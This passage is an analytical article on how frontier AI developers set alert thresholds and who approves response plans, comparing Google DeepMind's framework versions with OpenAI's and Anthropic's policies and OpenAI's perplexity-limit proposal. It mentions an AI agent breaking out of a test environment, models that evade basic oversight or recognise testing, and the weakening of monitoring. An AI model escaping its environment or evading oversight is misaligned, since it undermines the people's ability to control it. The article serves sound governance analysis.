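# Who approves the response when a frontier AI model reaches a risk threshold

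## What are alert thresholds and response plans, and what is there to approve?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Many have published a policy on how they will respond to the results. The policy usually describes a level of ability that the company considers dangerous unless it adds safeguards. Google also sets a lower level, called an alert threshold, as an early warning. A response plan is what Google decides to do when a model reaches that threshold. Someone inside the company has to judge whether the plan is good enough, and someone has to decide whether to release the model to customers. Companies differ in who does these jobs and how much power those people have.

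### Where the practice came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) set out the basic idea that a developer should state in advance how capable a model its current protections can handle, and should stop making its models more capable if they exceed that level. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its view, a good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability included ensuring that outsiders could check whether the company was keeping its promises, and that the policy would not change "in a rushed or opaque way".

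METR had reservations about its own idea. It expected voluntary commitments to fall short and did not want them to replace regulation. It also doubted that anyone could yet build tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. And it accepted that a developer might, in some scenarios, continue past its own limit if it judged its rivals' progress too dangerous and had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

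The first company policy was a week older than METR's page. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted it on 19 September 2023, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). METR had been consulting several parties before it published, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR's own work. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which created an internal Safety Advisory Group. Google's first edition dates from 17 May 2024, according to the version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

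Four days later, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would respond if a model met them. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign roles and responsibilities, but the text doesn't specify who inside a company should make the decision. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which included capability thresholds.

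### What the terms mean

A frontier model, as the Seoul signatories used the term, is roughly a general-purpose model that matches or beats the most advanced ones in existence. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead defines the frontier by comparison with Google's own models, and treats the many versions that come from one foundational training run as a single model. Later versions can therefore need new testing even though the model's name has not changed.

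A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe AI risks. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer says severe harm becomes possible unless it adds safeguards. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To define a CCL, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind doesn't quantify "severe", but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

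Early warning evaluations test a model's dangerous abilities to show how close it is to a capability threshold. Google DeepMind builds these evaluations around specific threats. It tries to test the model with the extra software and computing power that users are likely to add later, since the model could otherwise look weaker than it is.

An alert threshold is set a little below a CCL. Full assessments happen at intervals and models improve in between, so Google wants a signal that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. That signal can come from expert judgement and other information, not only test scores. The distance between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. It is hard to decide how wide the buffer should be, and if progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

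Since April 2026 Google has also had Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the ability to cause significant but less than severe harm. They are easy to mistake for alert thresholds because both are set below the CCLs, but an alert threshold marks a point before a model can cause severe harm.

The response plan is what the developer decides to do once a model reaches an alert threshold. It usually consists mainly of safeguards. Some limit what people can do with the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use or verifying who the users are. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable. Google DeepMind asks for a safety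 case when a model has reached a CCL. A response plan comes earlier, at the alert, and the framework's glossary describes it as preparation for future models that will reach the CCL.

### From test result to disclosure

Google's procedure uses all of these terms, so it is the easiest to follow from start to finish. Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google DeepMind runs a full assessment centered on early warning evaluations. Later versions get a lighter check, and repeat the full assessment only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff look more closely at how near it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with outside experts "as needed". They use the findings to draw up the response plan.

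If a model has reached a CCL or a Tracked Capability Level, Google DeepMind allows an external release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. The framework does not name that function. If a model has reached only the alert threshold, the April 2026 text provides for a response plan but does not name anyone who must approve it.

The company may then release the model with its safeguards, release it to fewer people, or hold it back. What it learns from monitoring after release can reopen the risk assessment. The last step is disclosure. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform government authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". On a plain reading, this does not cover a model whose risk Google considers mitigated. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for major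 deployments, with redactions where necessary. It can also disclose findings quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a finding, reached only the night before, about an upcoming model.

In practice the steps overlap. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and Google applies some safeguards during training.

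### What there is to approve

"Approving the response" covers several decisions, which can fall to different people. One is whether the model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI also relies on a judgement of all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out. This decision matters because, under Google's rules, a model that has reached neither a CCL nor a Tracked Capability Level counts as an acceptable risk without further argument.

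Then somebody has to judge whether the response plan is adequate. Under Google's framework, the plan may include updating the alert threshold if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This can be sensible, since models may become too capable for a test to be useful long before they become dangerous. But whoever accepts the plan may also be approving a change to the alert threshold.

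Whether the company may release the model or use it internally is a separate decision. A sound plan can still leave too much risk for a public launch, and the answer can differ for internal use. For misuse, such as help with weapons, Google DeepMind requires a finding that the residual risk from deployment is acceptable only before external release. For models that can speed up AI research, it also requires this finding before high-risk internal uses. OpenAI has a higher risk level, called Critical, at which safeguards must be in place even during development, so the decision becomes whether to continue building the model.

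Finally, somebody decides whether the rules may change. A company that can rewrite its thresholds can avoid acting on an unwelcome test result, so it matters whether the same person controls both the risk findings and the rules. Anthropic partly separates the two. Its chief executive and one designated officer normally approve risk findings, but the board must approve changes to the policy.

### Reviewing, approving and overseeing

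Much the same bodies are involved at every company, even where their names differ. A safety team runs the tests and drafts the reports. A management council of senior staff from several departments reviews that work. The chief executive often makes the final decision on a release. The board of directors supervises the chief executive and may leave detailed review to a committee of a few directors.

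Reviewers examine the evidence and give advice, while approvers have the authority to decide. Overseers supervise the approvers. They can usually see what the approvers decided and ask for explanations, and in some companies they can overturn the decision.

An invented company tests its models on twenty hacking tasks. Its alert threshold is twelve solved tasks, and it believes that a model able to solve seventeen would be dangerous. A new model solves fourteen. The safety team reports the score and proposes a release with stricter monitoring. The management council reviews the proposal, finds that nobody has tested the monitoring against attacks, and advises a month's delay. The chief executive approves a compromise in which a hundred trusted customers get the model now and everyone else waits the month. The board committee, whose role is oversight, receives the score, the advice and the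 decision, asks why the chief executive departed from the advice, and lets the decision stand. If the chief executive had been bound to follow the council's advice, the council would have been the approver, whatever its title. If the papers had never reached the committee, there would have been no oversight of this decision, even if company policy required it.

OpenAI describes such an arrangement, in which its Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its review.

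The verbs in company documents do not always show who makes the decision. OpenAI writes that the advisory group "oversees" the framework, but the leadership appoints the group's members and can reject their recommendations, so the group reviews deployments rather than approving them. The group does approve the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm.

### The nearest terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

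Of these three companies, only Google uses "alert threshold" and "response plan" as formal terms. OpenAI's closest equivalent to an alert threshold is an "indicative threshold", a preset score on an automated test which suggests that a model may have reached a capability threshold, whereas Google's alert indicates that a model is getting close. OpenAI's advisory group can then find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. OpenAI's counterpart to the response plan is the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the residual risk. OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it is unrelated to thresholds.

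Anthropic has capability thresholds but sets no formal alert point below them. Its nearest equivalent to a response plan is the Risk Report, in which the company discusses whether it has crossed a threshold, what safeguards it has in place, and whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. It publishes these reports every three to six months, whether or not a test has raised concerns. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed, or finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

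## How do developers decide where an alert threshold sits?

An alert threshold has to be low enough that a model cannot go from "no alert" to dangerous between one assessment and the next. How low depends on how fast models are improving, how long the company waits between assessments, and how much ability its tests miss. Google DeepMind has published no formula for this, but a simple subtraction captures the logic of its safety buffer:

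alert score = threshold score − (progress per month × months between assessments) − margin for abilities the tests failed to elicit

Eliciting an ability means getting the model to show it, for instance by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more computing time. Testers who do this badly get a lower score than a determined user would, so the formula subtracts a margin for what they missed.

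### An invented example

Suppose a company uses a test marked out of 100 and believes that a model able to score 80 would be dangerous without safeguards. Scores have been rising by 3 points a month, the company runs a full assessment every four months, and it thinks its testers may be missing up to 5 points of ability. The alert threshold is then 80 − (3 × 4) − 5 = 63.

A model that scores 62 just misses the alert at 63. Four months later, its successor scores 74 and triggers it. Even if the testers have missed 5 points, the successor's true level is 79, still below the threshold of 80, so the alert has come in time. But if progress doubles to 6 points a month and the alert stays at 63, the successor scores 86 and its true level may be 91, well past the threshold before anyone has written a response plan. To prevent this, the company must either lower the alert to 80 − (6 × 4) − 5 = 51 or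 test every two months instead of every four, which allows the alert to stay at 63.

Progress has in fact sped up this much. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one capabilities index, found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over four months, that is a gain of almost 5 points rather than 2. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that progress at the company had sped up further.

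A lower alert causes more false alarms. At 51, it would go off for models 29 points short of the threshold, and staff who keep investigating harmless models may stop taking alerts seriously. Shortening the interval between tests is expensive, and some of the most informative tests take longer than two months.

The formula also assumes steady progress, but a single new model can bring a sudden jump. A cautious company would therefore plan for the fastest plausible rate of progress rather than the average.

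The threshold score is the hardest number to justify, because the company has to decide how much harm counts as severe, what ability would make that harm possible, and what test result would reveal that ability. OpenAI's documents differ even on the first question. The framework it wrote for regulators covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident, which is a far lower bar than the one in its Preparedness Framework.

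### Google's method

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind allows alert thresholds to draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. In the February 2025 version, it tied the alert threshold to a specific set of early warning evaluations.

The broader definition lets experts raise the alarm about a model whose scores look harmless. But outsiders have a harder time checking whether a model has reached an alert threshold if the threshold is partly a matter of opinion. This already matters in practice because Gemini models have reached some of these thresholds.

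The interval between assessments also varies, because later versions of a model get a full assessment only if a lighter check finds signs of large gains. For that check, staff start with the model's size, its origins, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also rerun some of the automated danger tests. The buffer therefore has to allow for Google's release schedule and the chance that the lighter check will miss something. Google DeepMind can skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided the release would be an acceptable risk even if the model had reached a CCL.

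Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds only for Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It also runs early warning evaluations for the lower Tracked Capability Levels, but its framework does not provide for an alert or a response plan before a model reaches those levels. The omission may matter little for biological and similar weapons, because reaching the tracked level gives some warning before the CCL.

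It matters more for the level that concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. In February 2025 an almost identically worded level was a Critical Capability Level, so the provision for alerts covered it. By April 2026 Google had reclassified it as a Tracked Capability Level, which the provision doesn't cover. Google DeepMind now promises to assess the remaining risk periodically once a model has reached the level, but an alert would have been useful before then.

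Google uses a different kind of evidence for AI research and development. Its tests for weapons and hacking abilities have to be conservative, because other people may work much harder than Google's testers to draw those abilities out of a model. But Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to work much harder than Google itself at using its models to speed up AI research, so it may judge how close its models are to these CCLs partly from how much its own research has accelerated. The formula's margin for missed abilities can be smaller here because the company already uses the model for the purpose it is worried about.

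A company's own research speed is a late signal. The first of the two research CCLs applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. The February 2025 wording, "can or has been used", would also have covered a model that could cause the acceleration but had not yet done so. Under the newer wording, the acceleration is already under way when the model reaches the CCL, so any useful warning has to come from the alert threshold.

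The response plan can move the alert threshold, for good reasons or bad ones. In the invented example, suppose a model scores 65 and sets off the alert. Experts then find that the test's tasks are much easier than real attacks, and that a model would have to score 95 to be dangerous. Moving the alert to 95 − 12 − 5 = 78 is a reasonable correction. But the company could get nearly the same result by keeping the danger level at 80 and assuming that progress will slow to 1 point a month and that its testers miss nothing, which gives 80 − 4 − 0 = 76. An outsider who learns only that the alert has moved cannot tell which happened.

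The February 2025 framework didn't mention moving the alert as part of a response plan. If a model was far from the CCL, the plan could include more tests. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the plan could put release or further development on hold. The April 2026 passage on response plans doesn't mention a hold, although Google DeepMind still requires a finding of acceptable risk before it releases a model that has reached a CCL.

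### When the tests cannot settle the question

A buffer accounts for what may happen before the next assessment. Developers also have to decide what to do when they have just tested a model and still can't tell whether it has reached the threshold.

A score below a preset level on one of OpenAI's automated tests can help to show that a model has not reached the risk threshold. A score above that level doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI looks for more evidence. In some cases OpenAI was still "unable to rule out" that the model had reached the threshold, and treated it as having done so even without direct evidence.

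This puts the burden of proof on those who say the model is safe. If scores on the invented test could be wrong by 6 points either way, a model that scored 76 might really be at 82, so the company would treat it as above the threshold of 80. In effect, this lowers the threshold by the size of the uncertainty. OpenAI also treats the ability a model shows in one round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" but does not say how large they are. It also describes the "cannot rule out" standard as something it has applied in the past, without promising to apply it every time.

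Anthropic took a similar approach, using preset capability levels. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it said these levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say with confidence whether they had passed it.

Its main example is biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish.

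The buffer also has to cover that delay. If the decisive study in the invented example took six months, the company would have to allow for ten months of progress instead of four, and the alert threshold would fall to 80 − (3 × 10) − 5 = 45. At the doubled rate of progress, it would fall to 15, and nearly every model would trigger the alert.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. The burden was reasonable, but Anthropic doubts it will stay so at higher capability levels, where some safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Its uncertainty also weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. A risk that can't be ruled out may be reason enough for a company to add filters to its own model, but it is much less likely to persuade a competitor to stop training one.

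### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI has been moving towards thresholds that would apply to every leading developer. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI said governments should set shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop.

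The fullest version is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November and written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed because careful companies otherwise fall behind. It gave the example of an AI agent that broke out of one of its test environments in September. OpenAI then paused both training and tests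 on its strongest models, which it said had set it back against its competitors.

The post favours perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 per token means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

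Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had published the technical argument in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, so perplexity tracks progress better than a collection of separate tests. The post included OpenAI's internal scores, which Pachocki conceded would help competitors.

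Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but could not say what they would be. He also predicted that models would more often recognise when they were being tested, and that current auditing methods would work less well. He therefore argued that developers should agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The range of 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, and neither post specifies where the first limit should be.

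A shared limit of this kind would stop development until the milestone was met, whereas reaching one of Google's alert thresholds leads to a response plan. Unlike Google's thresholds, it would also measure general ability, with no direct connection to weapons or hacking. Mowshowitz's newsletter on the proposal quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. If that is right, a developer cannot tell from a perplexity score how close a model is to a particular danger.

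Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total error score of 1.4, but one treats the word as a single token and the other as two. The second model then scores 0.7 per token instead of 1.4 and looks far more capable. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for. Measuring per word or per character would remove much of the problem, though differences in the test text would still matter.

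The more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. The graph may not fully correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text, but if it is broadly right, a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

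In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast ability rises when perplexity stays the same, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The models allowed under a fixed cap would also become more dangerous each year.

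*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the one that predicts more accurately, because perplexity also depends on how confident the model is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expected that a developer could easily game the measure by worsening a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that this was possible but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

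Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the published scores and called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Even without a limit, a company could run a full assessment whenever perplexity fell by an agreed amount, instead of waiting for a release or a scheduled date. The company would still need tests for specific dangers and a way to detect gains from later training.

### Who can check the numbers?

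One objection to all these methods is that companies set the thresholds that bind them and mostly don't publish the numbers. Google DeepMind's framework gives no numerical alert thresholds. OpenAI's framework for regulators describes its risk levels in words and refers to "pre-determined" test scores without giving them. Some of Google's published definitions have become less precise. In the February 2025 version, a research CCL gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example, and a cyber CCL referred to cutting the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more. Neither figure appears in the April 2026 version.

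Companies have reasons for withholding information. Google DeepMind makes its disclosures to governments subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information. Anthropic redacts risk reports for reasons that include public safety, legal compliance, intellectual property and privacy. Safety is a strong reason to withhold the content of a biological weapons test or a description of which safeguards failed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the alert score. Knowing that a company investigates at 63 points out of 100 does not help anyone build a weapon. It might help a developer that wanted to keep its model's score just below the threshold, but the developer already knows its own threshold.

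The other defence is that the science is too immature for fixed numbers. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often be partly subjective for this reason, and Anthropic's experience with biology supports this. A published threshold score of 63 could imply more precision than anyone has, and a company might then ignore experts who were worried about a model that scored 60. These are reasons not to rely on the number alone, but a company could still publish a range, its estimate of how fast models are improving and the margin it allows for missed abilities, and then explain any decision to depart from them. Uncertainty is also a reason for a wider buffer, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has widened its buffer unless they know how large it was before.

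OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores shows that a company can release sensitive measurements when it thinks the safety benefit is worth the commercial cost. A threshold agreed between companies would also be harder for one of them to move when it became inconvenient. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, read the proposal as an elaborate way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that can change is still a limit while it applies, but it is a fair complaint about the current proposal. As Constantin noted, the post doesn't say who would check that companies were following the rules, or what would happen to one that broke them.

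## Who approves a response plan at Google?

Google's current framework does not name anyone who must approve a response plan. Between February and September 2025, it gave three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve one. Google DeepMind then removed their names. The framework still requires approval later, before a release or certain internal uses, but assigns that decision to an unnamed "governance function". Elsewhere, Google has named a forum that approves model releases, though its description of the forum doesn't mention response plans or alert thresholds.

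### Four versions of the framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and the wording on approval changed each time. Version 3.1 was the newest on Google DeepMind's list at the end of July 2026.

| Version | Who approves the response plan? | What needs approval before use? | Can work go on hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Nobody named | No approver named | Google "would" pause, or take other precautions |
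| 2.0 (February 2025) | Bodies "such as" three named councils | The safety case, before general public release | The plan "may" include a pause |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Nobody named | The safety case, before any external release and, for AI research risks, large-scale internal use | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Nobody named | The residual risk, before external release and, for AI research and misalignment risks, high-risk internal use | Not mentioned |

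Google DeepMind's first framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), had no governance section. The company promised to "formulate a response plan" once a model passed a set of early warning evaluations, but did not specify who would write or approve it. One of the framework's levels of protection required safeguards to withstand a red team (people who deliberately try to break them) before release, but no particular person or group had to accept the result.

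Google DeepMind had considered a firmer arrangement the previous autumn. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter to the British government, described a scheme in which staff would assign each frontier model a risk category before training, based on how well they expected it to perform, and apply that category's safeguards after training. Anyone who wanted to relax those safeguards could ask an expert committee to review the test results and decide whether to change the category. The safeguards would stay in place unless the committee changed it. Google DeepMind was only exploring this idea, and the framework it published seven months later had no such committee.

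Version 2.0 added a short governance section. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. Google DeepMind listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how Google was carrying out the framework.

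Version 3.0 of the framework removed that section and the names of the councils, and it no longer identified who would be responsible for governance. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its capability thresholds to identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies".

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind restored a three-sentence governance section. It describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with "clearly defined" responsibilities at every level. The structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems to more senior people. The section doesn't name a council or an officer, and it doesn't explain what triggers an escalation or who makes the final decision.

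### The three councils

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the best documented. By October 2023 it had been meeting regularly for more than five years. According to Google DeepMind's letter, the council's members were rotating senior leaders from different teams and functions in the laboratory. As of March 2026, its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described the council's job as evaluating research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for AI work.

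According to the letter, a dedicated team worked with a model's developers on an ethics and safety assessment, which they updated during development. The council considered this assessment and the test results. It then made recommendations on whether to continue developing or releasing the model, and on what conditions, so its role was to review rather than approve.

The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council, which works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. In February 2025, version 2.0 listed the AGI Safety Council as a possible approver. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described it as analysing risks and best practices and "making recommendations on safety measures".

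The Google Trust & Compliance Council is the hardest to identify because the framework gave only its name. It belongs to Google as a whole. Three months later, almost the same name appeared in connection with a lawsuit. Shareholders had sued leaders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on the company's behalf over alleged antitrust violations. Alphabet's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), filed on 30 May, set out the terms for ending the case. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Google would spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance structure. The changes included a committee of senior vice-presidents reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and a separate board committee on risk and compliance.

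Radical Compliance's *Google Promises Compliance Overhaul* (2025) calls a new in-house committee the Trust and Compliance Council, presumably meaning the committee of senior vice-presidents. Google DeepMind had already used that name in February, so either the settlement formalized an existing council or Google created a second one with the same name. If the two are the same, this is the only one of the three councils with a publicly known reporting line. The court kept jurisdiction over how Alphabet carries out the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). But the case was about competition law, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the judge will look at decisions about AI models.

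These accounts don't give a full list of members for any of the councils, or explain how the councils vote or what happens when members disagree. They also leave out whom the two DeepMind councils report to, and whether a chair must step aside when the council considers a launch that the chair's own staff worked on.

The leaders of the two DeepMind councils also helped write the framework. In the acknowledgements to version 2.0, Google DeepMind listed King among the people who led the work, and Ibrahim and Legg among those who made substantial contributions. They therefore knew the rules well. But Legg's council was also supposed to check whether Google was following them, and someone with less of a stake in the answer would be better suited to that task.

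### What "such as" and "and/or" left open

The three councils were joined by "and/or", so any one, any two, or all three could approve a plan, which makes seven possible sets of approvers. They were also only examples, introduced by "such as", so Google could have sent a plan to a different body instead and still followed the text.

Suppose a model reaches the alert threshold for hacking. The Responsibility and Safety Council finds that the proposed monitoring is untested, so it wants a delay. The AGI Safety Council thinks the model is too weak to pose an extreme risk and is content with the plan. The Trust & Compliance Council sees no legal obstacle and approves it. On a literal reading, the Trust & Compliance Council's approval is enough, even though the only council that examined the monitoring objected.

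On a more generous reading, "appropriate" could mean that each plan goes to the council best suited to review it. A plan for a model that might deceive its operators would go to the AGI Safety Council, and a plan that raises legal questions would go to the Trust & Compliance Council. Sending every plan to all three would be wasteful. But somebody would still have to decide which council was appropriate, and that person could choose the one most likely to accept the plan. The framework had no rule for making this choice or for settling a disagreement between councils. It also did not specify whether Google's management could overrule them.

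It is also unclear whether "approved" means that the two DeepMind councils could block a plan, since the company otherwise described both as making recommendations. Version 2.0 may have given them that power for the first time, or it may have used the word loosely for advice that management usually took.

### The approval moves from the plan to the release

Version 2.0 provided for two approvals, one of the response plan and one of the safety case. An "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached a misuse CCL, a category that then included the AI research thresholds. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the response plan approval and widened the safety case approval.

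Removing the approval requirement matters most for a model that sets off an alert but falls short of the CCL, like the successor model in the earlier invented example, which scored 74 against an alert of 63 and a danger level of 80. Under version 2.0, a governance body would have had to approve its response plan. Under version 3.0, staff still write a plan, but nobody has to approve it. Because the model is below 80, it also counts as an acceptable risk without a safety case. The governance function gets involved only if staff conclude that the model has reached the danger level, so the people who interpret the tests also decide whether the approver sees the case.

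Version 3.1 closes part of this gap. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the governance function must accept the residual risk once a model reaches the lower Tracked Capability Level. Google DeepMind has set no such level for hacking or harmful manipulation, so in those two areas a model can pass the alert threshold and go on sale without the framework requiring any approval.

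An approver who decides later knows more. At the alert stage the safeguards may exist only on paper, while a safety case can include the results of attacks on the finished safeguards. But the later approver also has less time and a launch date to consider. An objection that would have been easy to address months earlier may now mean delaying a product.

The later versions also require approval for more kinds of release. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only for public releases without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how, so Google could release a restricted preview without that approval. Since version 3.0, the requirement has applied to external releases of any size.

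Version 3.0 also began requiring approval before "large scale" internal use of a model that had reached one of the AI research CCLs. A model that speeds up AI research could cause harm without leaving the company, for instance by helping to produce more capable models faster than staff can learn to control them. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", and gives automating AI research and building internal security infrastructure as examples. Ten engineers using such a model to rebuild Google's security systems would now need approval, while thousands of employees using it to draft emails might not.

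Version 3.1 applies the same rule to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In version 3.0, the misalignment thresholds were "illustrative only" and no approval depended on them. Now the governance function must accept the residual risk before Google makes high-risk internal use of any model that has reached the level for stealth and situational awareness.

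When Google DeepMind decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it can consider how well the safeguards work, the size of the release, past incidents, and what other companies have already made public. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little risk, and the governance function may accept it for that reason. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. For AI research and misalignment, the factors Google DeepMind lists include the model's own tendencies instead of a comparison with competitors.

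Training can continue without this approval, even after a model has reached a CCL. Google DeepMind must still judge that it is protecting the model's weights well enough, but the framework says only that "we assess" this and gives the governance function no role in the assessment.

The removal of the "on hold" wording matters most here. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other precautions, such as more precise tests, to keep models from reaching a CCL unprotected. In February 2025 it wrote only that a response plan "may involve" a hold, and the wording was gone by version 3.0. A model that has reached a CCL still needs approval before release, but no equivalent requirement remains for training. Google could still choose to pause, but its framework no longer lists a pause as a possible response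 to an alert.

If monitoring after release leads to a material change in the safety case, staff must send the revised safety case to the governance function for review again. Under version 2.0, staff would have updated the safety case but would not have had to show it to anyone. The current text covers only revisions to the documents, and doesn't specify whether the governance function can order Google to withdraw the model.

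### Small releases without a full assessment

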